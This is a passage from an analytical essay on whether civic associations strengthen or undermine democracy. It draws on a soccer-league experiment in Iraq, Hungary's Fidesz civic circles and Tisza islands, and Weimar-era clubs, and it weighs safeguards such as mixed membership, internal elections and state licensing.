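| **Attended a mixed social event** | No detectable effect |
| **Used a voucher at a restaurant in mainly Muslim Mosul** | No detectable effect |

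The largest figure is partly due to players who kept training with their Muslim teammates, which men on all-Christian teams could not do because they had none. Mousa replies that 15 percent of the mixed teams later recruited other Muslim players, but most did not. The prize vote is stronger evidence, because players could not vote for a teammate.

Little changed outside the league. Having Muslim teammates did not make players more comfortable with Muslim neighbors or less likely to blame Muslim civilians for Christians' suffering. It raised their score on a measure of national unity by 0.43 standard deviations, mainly because more of them came to see ethnic and religious divisions as arbitrary. The experiment had at most 459 players, so it could have missed small effects on behavior.

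The league also took place under unusually good conditions that many ordinary clubs could not fully reproduce. Local Christian leaders supported it, and the Muslim players had also fled the Islamic State. Muslims made up only about a quarter of each mixed team, partly so that the Christians would feel comfortable.

The lack of effect on behavior toward strangers is the bigger problem for democracy. A German gymnast in 1933 might have liked the two socialists in his club, but defending the republic would have required him to object when the government arrested socialists he had never met. Mousa's results give little reason to expect that he would.

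### Programs that build local groups

Aid agencies have tried to strengthen local organization in many poor countries. Katherine Casey, Rachel Glennerster and Edward Miguel evaluated one such program in Sierra Leone in *Reshaping Institutions* (2012). They chose half of 236 villages at random to receive grants and help setting up committees that included women and young people. The program produced working committees and improved local facilities and the village economy, but it had no lasting effect on how villagers cooperated on other matters or on how much say women and young people had.

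A government can also give people new reasons to organize. *The Rural Margin of Territorial Peace* (2026) examines whether new institutional opportunities in Colombia led rural people to join more organizations, compared with townspeople in the same municipalities. The estimated effect on membership is positive, but if there were no real effect, chance alone would produce an estimate at least that far from zero about 36 times in 100. For formal collective action, the figure is about 15 in 100, but the rural-urban gap on that measure was already unstable before the change. The study therefore neither establishes nor rules out a useful increase.

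### Orbán's civic circles

In spring 2002 Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, narrowly lost power to a coalition of Socialists and liberals. At a mass rally after the election, Orbán asked supporters to spend the next three months forming small groups of friends, which he called civic circles. The movement's leaders later counted about 11,000 circles with 163,000 members. Even if they exaggerated, it was a mass movement, and by their count it had more members than all of Hungary's parties combined.

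Greskovits (2020), in *Rebuilding the Hungarian right through conquering civil society*, collected records of about 4,800 events that the circles organized or supported between July 2002 and April 2006. Most resembled ordinary club life, such as excursions, balls, lectures and giving toys to large families. Protests and election campaigning each made up 9 percent of the events. About 28 percent had some connection with a church, and 38 percent had a patriotic or nationalist theme. Many of these concerned the ethnic Hungarians who live in neighboring countries because of the peace treaty of 1920. Members were mainly educated, middle-class people such as teachers, lawyers and doctors, and more than half of the events took place in or around Budapest.

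Activists from the smaller right-wing parties trusted Orbán but not Fidesz officials, and the circles gave them a group they could join. From 2003 Fidesz brought many circle members into the party. Its membership grew sevenfold, and it added hundreds of local branches. Other circle members collected signatures and canvassed voters at home. Clubs had similarly supplied the Nazi Party with organizers and contacts, but Orbán had started the circles himself.

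It is uncertain how much the civic circles contributed to Viktor Orbán's return to power. Fidesz lost again in April 2006, at the end of the circles' busiest years. It won in 2010, after a leaked recording in which the Socialist prime minister admitted to lying and after a severe financial crisis. Greskovits does not compare how Fidesz did in similar towns with many and few circles, and he presents the movement as an addition to other explanations.

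It is also debatable whether the circles were an anti-democratic movement. Most of their protests were petitions, open letters and public statements, and Fidesz was then a mainstream party. But Orbán told the rally that "the country cannot be in opposition", which implied that his opponents could not truly represent it. After 2010 his governments weakened independent courts and media, changed the election rules in their own favor and restricted civic groups they did not influence. Elections continued, however, and voters removed Orbán in 2026. Hungary's democracy therefore eroded seriously, but it did not collapse as Germany's did.

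### The Tisza islands

Péter Magyar, a former official in Orbán's government, led the Tisza party to second place in the European election of June 2024. A month later he asked supporters to form local groups, which became known as Tisza islands. Atlatszo (2025), a Hungarian investigative news site, observed that he seemed to have copied the idea from Fidesz. According to the Taipei Times (2026), the islands organized charity drives, cookouts and political discussions before turning to full-time campaigning. The party counted about 4,000 of them, while *How Civil Society Defeated Orbán*, an essay in the Journal of Democracy, puts the number at more than 2,500. They had no formal structure or stable funding, according to Philea (2026), an association of European foundations.

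On April 12, 2026, Tisza won 55.3 percent of the vote and 141 of the 199 seats in parliament, enough to change the constitution. Fidesz's share fell from 54.1 percent in 2022 to 36.7 percent. Turnout was 79 percent, about nine points higher than in 2022, according to *Breaking the Spell* (2026), a factsheet for democracy campaigners.

According to the essay in the Journal of Democracy, the islands gave the opposition a nationwide campaign that it could not otherwise have run. That mattered because the outcome depended heavily on individual districts (The Loop, *Explaining Tisza's Hungarian breakthrough*). But Magyar also visited more than 700 towns and villages, and many voters were angry about the economy and corruption. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) considers these causes central but gives equal weight to civic mobilization, especially a grassroots campaign against vote buying.

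Nobody has yet shown how many votes the islands won. Islands were probably easiest to start where many people already wanted Orbán gone, so a higher Tisza vote near them would be weak evidence that they won votes. A better study would compare similar districts where islands formed earlier and later, and record how many volunteers each island had and how many voters it reached.

It is clearer that people can organize quickly even after a government has spent years weakening independent groups. The essay concludes that civic capacity in such a country may be "latent rather than absent" and may emerge when people think taking part could make a difference. It adds that loosely organized groups like the islands work best under competitive authoritarianism, in which rulers tilt elections in their favor but can still lose them. If voting no longer changed who governed, people would have less reason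 to start an island.

### One form, two purposes

| | Civic circles | Tisza islands |
|---|---|---|
| **Who called for them** | Viktor Orbán, 2002 | Péter Magyar, 2024 |
| **Number of groups** | About 11,000, by the leaders' count | 2,500 to 4,000 |
| **Ordinary activities** | Excursions, lectures, balls, charity | Charity drives, cookouts, discussions |
| **Party's next national victory** | 2010 | 2026 |
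| **What the party did in government** | Weakened courts, media and independent groups | Began to dismantle Orbán's system |

An observer could not have predicted how several new groups in a Hungarian town would affect democracy just from knowing that their members were friends who collected for charity and talked about politics. This supports the view that associations strengthen whichever side uses them. But it is weak evidence about choirs or chess clubs, because each of the two networks began with a politician's appeal and soon worked for that politician's party.

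The contrast between the two parties could also change. Tisza has governed only since spring 2026, and its majority lets it rewrite the constitution without the opposition's consent. Fidesz supporters have gone back to organizing. *A '70-es évek undergroundjába repített vissza a választások utáni egyik első DPK-gyűlés* (Német, 2026) describes right-wing journalists trying to regroup their side in "Digital Civic Circles" that summer.

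Both parties also neglected their groups after winning. According to Hargitai's (2026) commentary *Szigetüzem*, Orbán scaled back the circles in 2006 and dropped them in 2010, publicly funded party workers replaced the volunteers, and Fidesz lost touch with its supporters. In August 2026, an island member from Miskolc told Mohos (2026, *Magyar*) that the leadership had hardly been in touch since the election and that members had no real role in the party. Magyar apologized the same day and promised the islands a new structure.

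### Safeguards for new associations

Mixed membership is better supported by evidence than any other safeguard, mainly from Varshney's Indian cities and Mousa's league, though most of that evidence concerns relations between religious groups. But someone has to choose which groups to mix. An island that united rich and poor Tisza supporters would not have brought them closer to Fidesz voters, just as the Stahlhelm's mix of classes did not make it friendlier to socialists. Mixing is also difficult where people already distrust one another, as the Reichsbanner's founders found when most of their members were Social Democrats.

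Internal elections let members remove a leader who misuses the association. The Nazis abolished elections in the clubs they took over after January 1933, which suggests that they saw them as an obstacle. Magyar proposed that every island elect its officers by September 15, 2026, according to Népszava's *Magyar Péter szerint figyelni kell, nehogy a Tisza olyan legyen a végén* (2026). But elections help democracy only if most members support it. The Stahlhelm gave its members a real say, and they chose a nationalist program. Elections can even help a recruiter whom members like, since each victory adds to his standing.

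Independence from the state keeps a government from using associations as its instrument, as Rwanda's did with its compulsory Saturday meetings, but it doesn't stop an opposition party from using them. German clubs were largely independent of the state when the Nazis recruited in them, and the civic circles saw themselves as a defense against a hostile government. Independent associations also have to find their own funding. Népszava reports that Tisza plans to give the islands 200 million forints from the state funding that the party and its foundation receive. The islands would then have the stable income they lacked, but they would depend on a governing party for it. If AI left most people living on state benefits, as Kulveit and colleagues think possible, even membership dues would ultimately come from the government.

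Close ties to democratic parties seem to have protected many Catholics and socialists in Weimar Germany. They also helped moderate parties contain extremists in Belgium in the 1930s. But a party may not stay democratic. Fidesz was a normal competitor for power when it founded the civic circles, and people who joined in 2002 could not have known what it would do after 2010. Party ties can also make members wait for instructions, as Reichsbanner men did in 1933. Democratic associations would be safer with ties to several parties, so that no single leader could redirect or disband them all.

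To guard against takeover from within, an association could make new members wait a year before voting, replace only some officers at each election, or require a large majority to endorse a party. Such rules might have slowed Darré's capture of the farmers' league, but they would not have stopped a longtime member like Emil Wissner from recruiting in his gymnastics clubs.

Waiting periods also have a drawback, because a democratic movement needs to win over former opponents. *Magukra hagyta a Tisza a kampányban dolgozó aktivistáit?* (Gábor, 2026), an article in a pro-Fidesz newspaper, reports that some longtime island members resent that people who used to be hostile to them now have prominent roles in Tisza. A rule that favored longtime members might satisfy them but discourage converts. The evidence on all these rules comes from individual cases. Comparing how often AfD members become officers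 in German clubs with and without such rules would be a better test.

### Letting officials decide which groups are acceptable

A government could also fund or license only associations it considers democratic. This might weaken dangerous groups early, as Prussia's police measures against the Nazis may have done. But the Nazis got around Bavaria's ban by forming cover organizations.

Officials would also make mistakes. Suppose a country has 10,000 local groups, of which 100 secretly work for an anti-democratic movement, and officials judge 95 percent of each kind correctly. They would identify 95 of the 100 dangerous groups but also wrongly condemn 495 of the 9,900 harmless ones. More than five out of six condemned groups would be harmless, and many other groups might avoid politics to stay out of trouble.

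The greatest risk is that the next government inherits the same powers, as Papen took over Prussia's police in 1932. After 2010, Orbán's governments supported groups that shared their aims and pressured those that did not. Kulveit and colleagues warn of a similar problem if people relied on the state to protect their culture from harmful AI influence. The state would gain great power over what people could say and hear, and would have less reason to listen to them.

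Courts could instead punish violence, threats and fraud regardless of a group's beliefs. This would give officials much less discretion and would cover the SA's street violence and the Klan's whippings, but it would not stop a well-liked choir member from persuading his friends to join an extremist party.
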